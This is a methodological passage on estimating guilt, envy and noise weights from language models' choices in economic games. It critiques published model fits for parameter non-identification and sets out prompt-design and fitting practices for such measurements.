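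About 40% of the students were strongly altruistic. They would pay 86 cents to give their partner a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. About another 50% would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. For a player who is ahead, being willing to pay w per unit given corresponds to a guilt weight of β = w/(1 + w), so the two groups have weights of 0.46 and 0.13. Both are below 0.5, so with linear utility neither group would give anything in an ordinary dictator game, and their choices would look the same.

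The remaining 10% disliked being behind and were otherwise selfish. Nunnari and Pozzi list this group's envy weight, α, as 0.44. A player with that weight would pay up to α/(1 + α), or 30 cents, to take a dollar from a richer partner. Bruhin and colleagues report 78 cents, which matches α/(1 − α) and appears to be a sign error.

The social value orientation slider, which Ryan Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2011, has six main questions. Each shows a line of nine allocations, and the subject picks one. On one line the options run from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 and 100. The researcher averages the six choices and computes an angle:

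angle = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)]

An angle near zero indicates self-interest, 45 degrees indicates equal weight on both payoffs, and a clearly negative angle indicates competitiveness. The slider is therefore a quick way to check whether a persona has moved a model. However, one angle cannot determine two weights. A chooser with α = β = 0.6 scores about 35 degrees, while one who cares only about the total scores about 45 if ties fall in the middle of the line. Both scores count as "prosocial", and telling the two choosers apart takes nine supplementary questions.

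### A fit to ten open-weight models

Cook and colleagues, for example, used data from the dictator game alone. They studied ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, AllenAI and Meta. Each model chose the share p of a pot to offer. The estimates below exclude the researchers' tests with personas, disguised versions of the game and control vectors (direct adjustments to a network's internal activity).

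They also ran a "pie game", in which the partner picks which of the two parts to take. Even a selfish player does best by offering half, so the game tests comprehension and doesn't measure fairness. Nearly all the models they tested on it offered close to half.

For the dictator game they assumed that the model expects the partner to accept, and wrote its utility as

v(p) = (1 − p) − β·max(1 − 2p, 0) − α·max(2p − 1, 0)

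They call the guilt weight α and the envy weight β, but the formula above uses the usual letters, which are the other way round. They rounded the possible offers to tenths of the pot and used the logit rule to calculate the probability of each. They then chose the α, β and λ that maximize the likelihood of the observed offers, which is the product of their probabilities. They report the logarithm of each estimate, so OLMo 2's guilt weight, listed as 1.303, is exp(1.303) = 3.68.

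| Model | Guilt β | Envy α | Noise λ | β if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
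| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.49 |

Eight of the nine fitted guilt weights are above 1. Taken literally, a weight above 1 means that the model would burn its own money to get closer to equality, behaviour that Kerschbamer describes as "essentially never observed in experiments" with people. None of the ten models could burn money, because the two payoffs in a dictator game always add up to the pot.

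The high values are a product of the design. Compare each offer with the equal split. Offering less than half, by an amount e, lowers utility by (2β − 1)e. Offering more than half by e lowers it by (1 + 2α)e. The logit rule divides both by λ, so the probabilities depend on only two numbers:

(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

For Mistral v0.3, the published estimates imply that the equal split is 2.2 times as likely as an offer of 40% and 3.6 times as likely as an offer of 60%. These two ratios cannot determine the three parameters β, α and λ. A model with β = 0.90, α = 0.16 and λ = 0.103 has the same odds for these and every other offer, but it would not burn money.

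The last column of the table gives the guilt weight that fits each model's offers equally well if the envy weight α is zero and the noise scale shrinks to match. All of these values are below 1 except OLMo 2's, because OLMo 2 made generous errors more often than selfish ones. Its guilt weight would also fall below 1 if α could drop to about −0.25, but estimating α in logarithms rules out negative values.

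The offers fit equally well along a whole line of values, but the published standard errors do not reflect this. For Mistral v0.3, the standard error on the guilt weight is about 5%. That precision cannot come from the offers, so it probably reflects where the fitting routine started. The researchers varied the size of the pot, but this could not identify the weight because every dictator game has the same one-for-one exchange rate.

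Cook and colleagues also describe the noise scale λ as small and take this as a sign that the Fehr-Schmidt function explains the choices well. But λ is a third of the pot, which is large enough that a purely selfish chooser would keep everything only 27% of the time. λ also moves along the same line as the weights, so its size is as uncertain as theirs.

The offers do establish whether each guilt weight is above or below 0.5. It is above 0.5 for eight models, whatever the noise scale, and below 0.5 for Maverick. Another problem with Maverick's exact estimate is that the fitted function predicts that 64% of its offers lie between 10% and 40% of the pot, but the researchers report that the Llama 4 models tended to alternate between offers near zero and offers near half. A linear utility function cannot produce peaks near both zero and half, because it only rises or only falls between them.

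Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing in every run, so the researchers could not fit it. They infer that its guilt weight is very low, but the offers show only that it is below 0.5, since a chooser with β = 0.4 and almost no noise would also offer nothing every time. Gemma does not seem to have misunderstood the task, because it offered close to half in the pie game. A menu with m = 3 would show whether its guilt weight is above or below 0.25.

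### Comparing the models with people

Cook and colleagues conclude that every fitted model except Maverick is notably more inequality-averse than people typically are. They compare their estimates with human values from Nunnari and Pozzi, ln(α) = −0.86 and ln(β) = −0.71.

Nunnari and Pozzi use α for envy, as most economists do, but Cook and colleagues use it for guilt, so a reader who matches the two sets of figures by letter compares the models' guilt with people's envy. Nunnari and Pozzi's average envy weight is 0.425, whose logarithm is −0.86. The second figure, a logarithm of −0.71, is harder to explain because it corresponds to a weight of 0.49, while the average human guilt weight in the cited paper is 0.291, whose logarithm is −1.23.

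Matching the weights correctly widens the gap in guilt between models and people. The average human guilt weight is 0.29, or 0.33 in Nunnari and Pozzi's larger data set, where the highest of 144 estimates is 0.97. Eight of the models have a guilt weight above 0.5 under any interpretation of their offers, so the conclusion still holds for guilt, although the data don't show how large the difference is. It does not hold for envy, because most of the models' offers fit an envy weight of zero as well as they fit one of 1.7 or 2.

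The human estimates also make the comparison imprecise, because only three of the 42 human studies in the larger data set estimated guilt from a standard dictator game, and most used menus with varying prices. A fair comparison would give the models the same menus.

### Parameter recovery

A researcher can find these problems before sending any prompts by using a method called parameter recovery. The researcher simulates how an agent with known weights would answer the planned menus, estimates the weights from those answers, and checks whether the estimates match the known values. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much the estimates vary around the true weights.

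Suppose a researcher plans to run an agent with β = 0.6 and λ = 4 through each of the three giving menus in the table 100 times. Under the logit rule, the agent gives in 35% of runs at m = 1/3, 65% at m = 1 and 99% at m = 3. The standard large-sample formula implies that the fitted values will scatter around the true ones with standard deviations of about 0.03 for β and 0.7 for λ, so this plan can measure the agent's guilt weight. If the researcher instead spends all 300 runs on the menu with m = 1, the simulation fails, because many combinations of β and λ fit each set of answers equally well. More runs would estimate the giving rate more precisely but still wouldn't separate β from λ.

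The check should cover the full range of weights that the real models might have. With the same three menus, the estimate for an agent with β = 0.95 has a standard deviation of about 0.11, nearly four times as large, because no menu has a threshold near that value. Adding 100 runs of the menu in which the agent can burn 12 points would cut the standard deviation to about 0.05. That menu is worth including for models that may have guilt weights near or above 1, even if hardly any human would burn the points.

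Recovery is equally useful when a study finds that a type is absent. Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish group among their students. To check that their method could have detected one, they simulated data that contained a selfish group, and the method found it. A study that reports no competitive models should run the same check with a simulated competitive agent. An agent with β = −0.3 and little noise keeps everything in all the giving menus, as a selfish agent does, so only the option of paying to reduce the partner's payoff can distinguish the two.

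Some simulated agents should have no utility function. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 agents that divided the points at random over 25 rounds, to confirm that their consistency test would detect them. For the models that stay fair, an agent that follows a rule is more informative. An agent that always takes the option with the smaller gap between the payoffs, however many points it gives up, gives in all three giving menus and also burns the 12 points, so its fitted guilt weight rises above 1. Without the burning menu, it would be indistinguishable from an agent with β = 0.9 and very little noise.

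## Putting the choices to a language model

A simulated agent responds only to payoffs, but a language model responds to a prompt that must also specify who is choosing, what the points are worth, who gets the remaining points and what form the answer should take. Any of these details can change the model's choices, and therefore the estimated weights, even if the payoffs stay the same.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested how well estimates carry over between differently worded versions of the same task. They wrote many versions of seven standard decision tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games, varying the framing and style but keeping the payoffs the same. They then fitted a behavioural model to the answers from some versions and used it to predict the answers to another. Its predictions were often less accurate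 than those of a model fitted directly to that version. A guilt weight estimated with one prompt may therefore predict the same language model's choices poorly under another prompt.

### Player or adviser

A dictator prompt can address the language model directly as the dictator, describe a "Player A" and tell the model to assume that role, or describe Player A and ask for advice. Cook and colleagues compared all three. The table shows average offers as a share of the pot when they did not ask for a rationale.

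| Model | Adviser | Direct address | Role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

The perspective hardly matters for OLMo 2, but it determines whether the guilt weight β for Mistral Small 3.1 is above or below 0.5. The published β of 1.53 implies an average offer of about 43%, which matches the choices made as Player A. An average offer of 16% would put β below 0.5.

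An adviser's answers are also harder to interpret. A model that tells Player A to keep everything may place no weight on the recipient, or it may be serving the person who asked.

The gap can be even wider in the ultimatum game. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offers 92% of a 10-dollar pot when it plays for itself against another AI, and 20% when it advises a person. Only the adviser prompts opened with a request for help with "an economic problem", so the comparison can't separate the effect of the change in perspective from the effect of framing the question as economics.

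### Stakes, partners and hints

With a linear utility function, multiplying every payoff by ten does not change which option is best, but it does make the choices less noisy if λ stays the same. Some models fit this description, since pot size made no meaningful difference to the offers in Cook and colleagues' dictator games.

Other models respond to the stakes, but not all in the same direction. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, each tenfold increase in the pot lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average offer by 13 percentage points and raised Gemma 3's by 6. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tests ten models at stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's ultimatum offers fell steadily as the stakes rose. The name of the unit can also matter. In Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, Gemini 2.0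 Flash was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin". If a model's most common choice changes with the stake, no single β describes it, and a fit that pools the stakes will treat some of the change as noise.

Offers also depend on whether the partner is a person or an AI. With a person as the partner, a DeepSeek model's average ultimatum offer rose by 27 points and Gemma 3's fell by 24. These differences may reflect beliefs about who is likely to reject an offer. In a later revision, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that even very generous offers reflect the risk of rejection.

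The dictator game removes that risk, but the prompt's wording can bring it back. In Cook and colleagues' version, the recipient may still "reject" the offer, though this doesn't affect the dictator's payoff. Gemma 3's explanation for a minimal offer was partly that the partner would likely take something over nothing. A dictator prompt that never mentions acceptance avoids this confusion.

Some prompts also contain advice. Polachek and colleagues reused the instructions from an experiment with people in India that was designed to elicit low offers. These instructions include an explanation that the smallest possible offer leaves the proposer with the most money if the responder accepts any positive amount. DeepSeek-R1's ultimatum offers averaged 4% under these instructions, and we can't tell whether that reflects self-interest or compliance with the hint. GPT-5.1 offered 45% despite the hint.

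The same instructions began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. The researchers repeated this request at the end of a second version, and seven of the ten models offered more, although the repetition added no information.

### Order, labels and answer format

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that swapping the order of two actions in a prompt lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such effects were uncommon among the twelve open-weight models in the study. Presenting the same information differently altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content altered it in 56 of 111. The content changes included labelling the two actions as acting fairly and exploiting, which is a reason to name the actions with plain letters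 instead.

Even plain letter labels can influence a model's choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios labelled A and B. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o put more than 99% of the probability on one of the labels, on average. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since either answer leads to the same portfolio. It matters more when estimating weights, because the most informative menus include ones where the model finds the two options almost equally attractive.

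They correct for this by presenting every menu twice, with the options swapped. Let d be the model's preference for the first option over the second, and b its bias toward the label A, both in log-odds. The log-odds of answering A are d + b when the first option is labeled A and −d + b when it is labeled B, so half the difference is d.

Suppose a model chooses between an equal split of 50 points each and an unequal split of 90 for itself and 10 for its partner. The log-odds of answering A are 3 when A is the equal split and 1 when A is the unequal one. Then d = 1, and with λ = 4, β = 0.55. A researcher who used only one order would get 0.65 with the first or 0.45 with the second, so the order would determine whether the model appeared to prefer equality.

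The number of options also affects the choices. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio worse than both of the others, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed in every model. The logit rule assumes that these odds stay the same, so weights estimated from two-option menus may not predict choices from longer ones.

Wang and colleagues compared open-ended answers with choices from a list of 21 amounts, for four models and five decisions in standard games. The format significantly changed the answers in 55% of the comparisons. They recommend open-ended answers, which suit tasks where the model names an amount to give. Two-option menus require the model to pick one of the options, so a study should not pool those choices with open-ended answers.

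They also found that asking for 25 decisions in a single prompt made the smaller models less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B's consistency index fell from 0.968 to 0.756 in the division task. Asking one question per turn avoids this. Buchanan and Foster start a new session for each question, which also prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones.

### Reasoning and the system prompt

In Cook and colleagues' dictator games, asking for a rationale changed average offers by at most about 6 points. Longer reasoning may have a larger effect. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, asking for step-by-step reasoning made behaviour more stable across wordings on average, though not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons by default, did better than the other models. Answers with and without reasoning could therefore yield different weights, so researchers should estimate the weights separately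 for each.

The system prompt can also affect a model's choices. Einwiller and colleagues tried an empty one, three very short ones and four long ones that companies had written for their own assistants. The short prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", made little difference to most models. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, markedly more generous, as did the prompt for xAI's Grok. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude had no significant effect.

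An estimate made with an empty system prompt may not describe the assistant that the public uses. A test of selfish personas should change only the persona in the system prompt.

### When the model knows the game

The training text of language models includes the research on these games. In one example published by Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about an ultimatum offer includes the line "in many experiments, proposers tend to offer around 30-40%". If the model then offers 30%, it may be reproducing a published average, in which case the fitted weights would describe the people in those experiments.

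Recognizing the game can also push the estimates towards selfishness, because textbooks contain both the human average and the theoretical prediction that a proposer will offer almost nothing. GPT-5 mini's ultimatum offers averaged 7.5% in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, and it justified an offer of 1% with the standard argument that a rational responder accepts any positive amount.

It is unclear how much recognition matters. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the models' rationales that copying the experimental literature plays little or no role. But they caution that a rationale does not reliably show how the model chose its offer, and a model could reproduce a finding without citing it.

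One remedy is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer no longer earns the most points. In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should reject offers below 40 and accept those above. Each model faced the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, so the results did not depend on how generous its own proposals were.

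Only one of the twelve models placed its threshold where the payoffs required, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. Another had a threshold only in the altered game, at the level typical of people. We would expect that last result from a model that repeats a published finding. The models without a threshold did not respond to the payoffs, a failure that need not involve memory.

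Another remedy is to disguise the game. Cook and colleagues recast the dictator game as a currency trade, in which a trader may offer a buyer a discount on a position worth 100,000 dollars. If the buyer refuses, the trader still receives the full value. The discount stands for the gift, and the trader earns most by offering none. Offers shifted towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. Cook and colleagues infer from the models' written reasoning that the disguise worked at least partly by steering the models away from the literature on dictator games.

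However, the disguise also changes which norm applies. People often expect someone who receives a windfall to share it, but they don't usually expect a trader to give a discount to a buyer who has no claim to one. A model could offer zero because it no longer recognises the experiment, or because it correctly recognises that sharing is unusual in the new situation. The disguised game is therefore not a purer measure of the model's preferences than the textbook game.

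A second disguise, such as a story about two people dividing the proceeds of something they found together, would help separate the two explanations. If the model shares the money in that story but not in the currency trade, and recognises the dictator game in neither, the norm is the more likely explanation.

Cook and colleagues describe a proposal by Gui and Toubia (2023) to tell the model how the experiment varies between conditions. Without this information, a model might infer more from a change than the researcher intended, such as that a larger pot means a richer partner. Disclosure makes comparisons between conditions more stable, but a model trained on the literature can still recognize the experiment. Disclosure is therefore better suited to measuring the effect of a single change than to estimating a baseline weight.

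### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

When a language model answers with a single letter, it first computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The scores determine the odds of answering A over B:

P(A)/P(B) = exp[(s_A − s_B)/τ]

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores, and τ is the sampling temperature, which the researcher sets, unlike the noise scale λ. The formula has the same form as the logit choice rule.

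Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from seven open-weight models, with τ set to 1. One pass through the network gives the exact odds for a menu. For five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude, they had to estimate the odds from repeated answers.

The researchers studied attitudes to risk using pairs of portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. They defined a portfolio's utility as its expected return minus a risk weight times its average squared return. They then regressed the gap between the two portfolios' scores, corrected for order, on the differences in expected return and average squared return. The ratio of the two coefficients gives the risk weight, and the scale of the scores cancels out.

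The same approach can be applied to fairness. Take two of the giving menus from the previous section, in which the player gives up 12 points. Suppose the log-odds of giving are 0.6 when each point given is worth one point to the partner, and −0.6 when it is worth a third of a point. Then

(24β − 12)/λ = 0.6

(16β − 12)/λ = −0.6

which gives β = 0.6 and λ = 4. These values predict log-odds of 4.2 in the menu where each point given is worth three. If the model's scores imply something else, the utility function is wrong for this model, because the scores contain no sampling error. Buchanan and Foster interpret the scatter around their own fitted lines in this way.

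This method has two limitations. It covers only answers that a model gives without reasoning first. Reasoning text varies from run to run and changes the odds of the final answer, so a study that allows reasoning has to sample responses. A model may also put some of its probability on tokens other than the offered letters. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on such tokens, which a researcher who compares only the scores for A and B would miss.

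### Why 1,000 samples are not 1,000 subjects

A thousand runs of one prompt use the same network and input, so they differ only in the random draw of tokens, whereas a thousand people differ from one another and their average choice is informative about a population. If the answer is a single letter, the runs only approximate a probability that the model's token scores already give exactly.

Araujo and Uhlig reduced their repetitions from 100 to 50 per prompt because the answers varied so little. They still report a standard error of half a percentage point for the DeepSeek model's average offer, calculated as if the 1,450 answers were independent. Those answers come from 16 combinations of stake and player types, which explain 94% of the variation.

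Adding wordings reduces the uncertainty much faster than adding runs of the same wording. Suppose a model chooses the equal split half the time on average, and the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points. With a thousand runs in total, the standard error of the estimated average is about 20 points if every run uses the same wording, 6.5 if the runs are divided equally among ten wordings, and 2.5 if they are divided equally among a hundred.

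Testing even a hundred wordings on one model shows only how that model responds. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, found that the effects of personas and framings on choices in dictator games differed between models without a clear pattern, so a correction estimated for one model may not work for another.

### A protocol

1. Decide whose behaviour the weights should describe: a player or an adviser, facing a person or an AI, with an empty system prompt or the one that users encounter. Keep this the same in every comparison.
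2. Write at least ten wordings with identical payoffs. Leave out moral labels, advice about how to earn the most and, in dictator menus, any mention of accepting or rejecting.
3. Present each two-option menu in a new session and in both orders. Add a few menus with identical options to measure the pull of the labels.
4. Include payoffs for which the textbook answer and the best-paying answer differ, and at least two disguises with different norms about sharing.
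5. In separate sessions, ask the model whether it recognises the game.
6. Read the option probabilities if the model allows it. Otherwise, sample each wording in both orders, and report how often the model gives an invalid answer.
7. If reasoning matters to the question, collect answers with reasoning as a separate data set.
8. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole wordings, not individual answers, and set some wordings aside to test the fitted weights.

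## Fitting the parameters and separating them from noise and beliefs

Once the answers are in, the researcher looks for the weights and the noise scale that make those answers most probable. Suppose a language model faces menu j in nⱼ runs and picks the equal split in kⱼ of them. Any candidate values of β and λ give the equal split a probability Pⱼ under the logit rule. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the answers:

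log L = Σⱼ [kⱼ·log Pⱼ + (nⱼ − kⱼ)·log(1 − Pⱼ)]

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the values with the highest total.

### How weight and noise trade off

Suppose a model picks (5, 5), meaning 5 points for itself and 5 for its partner, over (8, 2) in 90% of runs. The equal split scores 5 and the alternative scores 8 − 6β, so the log-odds of the equal split are (6β − 3)/λ. A rate of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, which gives

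β = 0.5 + 0.37λ

Every pair of values on this line has the same likelihood. For example, β = 0.61 with λ = 0.30 implies moderate guilt and fairly steady choices, while β = 0.83 with λ = 0.90 implies much stronger guilt and three times the noise.

Adding the menu (6, 6) against (9, 5) separates them. The model again gives up 3 points by choosing the equal split, but this now closes a gap of only 4, so the log-odds of choosing it are (4β − 3)/λ. The model should pick it 13% of the time if β = 0.61 and λ = 0.30, and 59% of the time if β = 0.83 and λ = 0.90. If the model picks (6, 6) once in ten runs, that result is about 180 times as probable under the first pair of values as under the second.

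In the logit model, the information in a run is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the language model is indifferent and about 0.01 when it picks one option 99% of the time. If two menus have equally large payoff differences, about 25 runs at 99% are therefore as informative as one run at 50%. Buchanan and Foster describe a two-wave design for this reason. The first wave covers a broad range of menus and gives rough estimates, and the second concentrates on menus where those estimates predict near-indifference. The drawback is that each language model then faces different menus, so they kept a common set for their own comparisons.

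The noise scale λ also depends on the sampling temperature. When a model answers with a single letter, λ is proportional to the temperature, so halving the temperature halves the estimated λ but leaves the guilt weight β unchanged. If a company hides the temperature, a researcher can still estimate β but cannot compare the model's λ with another model's.

### When the fit goes wrong

Some language models give the same answer in every run. Suppose a model always picks (5, 5) over (8, 2) and always picks (9, 5) over (6, 6). The likelihood keeps rising as λ falls towards zero, and in the limit every β between 0.5 and 0.75 fits perfectly. Fitting software will still return a single estimate of β, but it will depend on the starting point, and λ will end up at the software's lower limit. The report should therefore give the interval for β. Adding a choice between (6, 6) and (9, 4), where the threshold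 is 0.6, would narrow it. For an open-weight model, the token scores solve the problem because they give the odds even when one answer almost never appears.

In the opposite symptom, the guilt weight β and the noise scale λ both grow without limit. This happens if the model picks (5, 5) over (8, 2) 90% of the time and (6, 6) over (9, 5) equally often. No positive λ can reproduce those rates. Given 90% in the first menu, the logit rule allows at most 81% in the second, where the same 3-point sacrifice closes a smaller gap. The fitted rates approach that limit as β becomes so large that the sacrifice hardly matters and λ rises to match. This pattern is a reason to suspect that the model follows a rule of splitting evenly.

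Llama 4 Maverick's dictator offers show another kind of misfit. They tended to be near zero or near half of the pot, but the fitted function predicted that most would fall in between.

A finite mixture can describe such data better. It assumes several types of chooser, each with its own weights and noise, and estimates how common each type is:

L = Πᵢ Σₜ πₜ·Lᵢ(βₜ, λₜ)

Here πₜ is the share of type t, and Lᵢ is the likelihood of all of unit i's choices. In van Leeuwen and Alger's study, each unit is a person, and two or three types fit much better than a single representative chooser.

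The right unit is less clear for a language model. Lu and colleagues put every scenario to GPT-4o in a separate conversation, so the answers shared only the model and the instructions. A mixture is easier to interpret if the unit is a conversation with several choices, or a particular wording of the prompt. If one wording produces all the zeros and another produces all the even splits, the "types" are framing effects.

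Some answers may also ignore the payoffs altogether. To allow for these lapses, the researcher assumes that with probability ε the model picks at random from the n options:

P(i) = (1 − ε)·[logit probability of i] + ε/n

Ordinary logit errors become rare when one option is much better, but lapses do not. An easy menu such as (8, 8) against (5, 5) can therefore reveal lapses. A model with λ = 0.30 and no lapses should get this wrong about once in 22,000 runs, so an error rate of 5% suggests lapses in a tenth of the answers. Ignoring lapses mostly inflates the noise estimate. For example, suppose a model has true values β = 0.61, λ = 0.30 and ε = 0.1, and the researcher fits its choices without a lapse term, using equal numbers of runs of (5, 5) against (8, 2), (6, 6) against (9, 5) and the easy menu. The estimated λ doubles to 0.60, while β rises only to 0.62.

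A bias towards one label can distort β. If each menu appears in both orders, the researcher can estimate the bias as a separate constant.

Standard errors can be wrong even when the estimates are sound. Lu and colleagues estimate the envy weight α at 0.035, with a standard error of 0.005. They calculated their standard errors by resampling 50 sessions, but every session contained the same 18 prompts, so resampling measures little more than the randomness of GPT-4o's answers to fixed wordings.

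Changing the instructions can have a much larger effect. The researchers also ran the games with the exact instructions that human subjects had read. They describe the overall pattern as similar, but GPT-4o now cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even after the other player had defected, which it had done in only 2% of runs before. In a game that pays 25 each for mutual defection, and 10 to the cooperator and 90 to the defector when only one player defects, cooperating after a defection has the higher utility only if α is below −0.19, ignoring the Kantian weight κ. The instructions could therefore shift the estimate of α by many times its standard error.

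### Beliefs about the other player

In a strategic game, the payoffs depend on both players' moves, so a player's choice also reflects what they expect the partner to do.

In one sequential prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 65 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. A selfish first mover who expects the partner to answer defection with defection expects 25 from defecting and 10 + 55q from cooperating, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates in return. The first mover therefore cooperates if q is above 0.27. A researcher who assumes q is below that threshold would wrongly attribute this cooperation to guilt or another social motive.

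The second mover's response to cooperation is easier to interpret because the first move has already happened. With no envy or Kantian concern, the second mover cooperates if β is above 0.31, whatever they believe about other players.

To separate preferences from beliefs, Van Leeuwen and Alger ask each subject, in every game, how likely the other player is to make each move. They enter the answers in the utility function, and as a check they also assume that subjects predict others' behaviour correctly. Lu and colleagues likewise ask GPT-4o for its beliefs, which makes it possible to see how much of its cooperation cannot be explained without guilt.

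Their ultimatum games are the clearest example. In one version, the proposer offers either 50 each or 85 for itself and 15 for the responder, and a rejection leaves both with 10. GPT-4o estimated, on average, a 36% probability that a responder accepts the unequal offer. At that probability, the unequal offer is worth 37 points to the proposer, so even a selfish player would offer 50. A selfish player would also choose the even offer in two of the other five versions. In the remaining three, the unequal offer is worth at most three points more than the even one. GPT-4o made even offers in 92% to 100% of runs, but these are weak evidence of guilt because a β of about 0.09 would be enough to explain them.

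This calculation assumes that GPT-4o acts on its stated beliefs, but there is some reason to doubt that it does. Across the six prisoner's dilemmas, it cooperated as first mover in 97% of runs but expected only 53% of others to do so. The human averages were 30% and 33%. Lu and colleagues call this an inconsistency between belief and action. A generous player can reasonably expect others to be less generous, so the gap alone does not show a problem. But GPT-4o may not have used its stated probabilities when choosing, and the prompts did not specify whether the other participant was a person or an AI. Any error in the beliefs would distort the weights.

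A researcher can test whether beliefs about the partner drive GPT-4o's cooperation by stating the partner's behaviour in the prompt, for example "the other player cooperates 30% of the time", and varying the number. If GPT-4o's first move does not change, those beliefs are probably not the cause.

### Why the Kantian weight is hard to estimate

The Kantian weight κ applies to the payoff a player would get if the other player used the same strategy. Van Leeuwen and Alger point out that a player who cared only about this payoff would ignore beliefs, so they need data on beliefs to estimate κ. The estimate becomes unreliable if the stated beliefs mirror the player's own strategy.

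To see why, take a player who cooperates when moving first and is deciding what to do as second mover after the other player cooperates. Let R be the payoff each player gets from mutual cooperation, and T the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. In all twelve of the prisoner's dilemmas and trust games in these two studies, the cooperator then gets 100 − T. If the player is sure that the other will cooperate first, the log-odds of cooperating are

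[(1 − κ)(R − T)/2 + κ(R − 50) + β(T − 50)] / λ

The halves appear because the player is equally likely to move first or second. The same expression also describes a player with no Kantian concern, a guilt weight of (β + κ)/(1 + κ) and a noise scale of λ/(1 + κ). For example, a player with κ = 0.2 and β = 0.52 responds to cooperation exactly like one with κ = 0 and β = 0.6, apart from the rescaled noise, and no choice of R and T can separate them.

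Variation in beliefs can separate the Kantian term from guilt and self-interest. A player who thinks the other will cooperate first only 30% of the time expects the second mover's decision to arise seldom, so guilt and self-interest have less influence on the plan for that decision. The Kantian term stays the same because it assumes that the other player uses one's own strategy. A player whose stated beliefs copy that strategy always reports 100%, which removes this variation.

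The first move does not help much in estimating κ either. A player who expects cooperation in return gets 65 points by cooperating and 25 by defecting, so self-interest already makes cooperation nearly certain. Raising κ makes it only slightly more likely, and such a small change is hard to detect in the data.

People often overestimate how many others would act as they do, which is known as the false consensus effect. Van Leeuwen and Alger treat it as a mistaken belief, separate from Kantian concern. Researchers can distinguish the two only if they have measured the belief. A language model that writes its strategy and its beliefs in one answer may derive one from the other, so asking for them in separate sessions is safer.

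GPT-4o's stated beliefs did not mirror its strategy, but they varied little across the twelve games. Its average estimate of the probability that the other player would cooperate or invest first stayed between 48% and 61%. Lu and colleagues estimate κ at 0.05 and doubt that this value reflects Kantian reasoning.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

In games with several rounds, a choice also depends on how far ahead the player looks. Abels and colleagues built the Preference-Behavior Model to estimate the weights together with features of decision-making such as this one.

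They fitted it to three games that last one to five rounds. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared benefit. In a collective-risk dilemma, they contribute to avoid a possible loss, and in a common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock. In each round, the language model receives 10 tokens and picks a whole number from 0 to 10. Its partner is a script whose rule is included in the prompt, so there is no need to ask the language model for its beliefs about the partner, as long as it understands the rule and relies on it.

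The model uses the normalised utility function with weights on material payoffs, equality and the environment. It values an action a in situation s by the immediate change in utility, ΔU, plus the discounted value of the rounds that follow:

Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δ·V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. The player maximises its final utility when δ = 1 and considers only the current round when δ = 0.

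Even a player who normally plans ahead may sometimes consider only the current round. With probability ω, the model therefore replaces Q with the immediate change in utility alone. In either case, the probability of an action follows the logit rule with one addition:

p(a) ∝ exp[value(a)/λ + b·repeat(a)]

The term repeat(a) is 1 if a is the same as the previous action and 0 otherwise, so a positive b favours repetition. (Abels and colleagues use the precision, 1/λ, and write it as β.) Lapses complete the choice rule:

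P(a) = (1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·p_full(a) + ω·p_one(a)] + ε/11

The labels "full" and "one" stand for planning over all remaining rounds and over the current round only.

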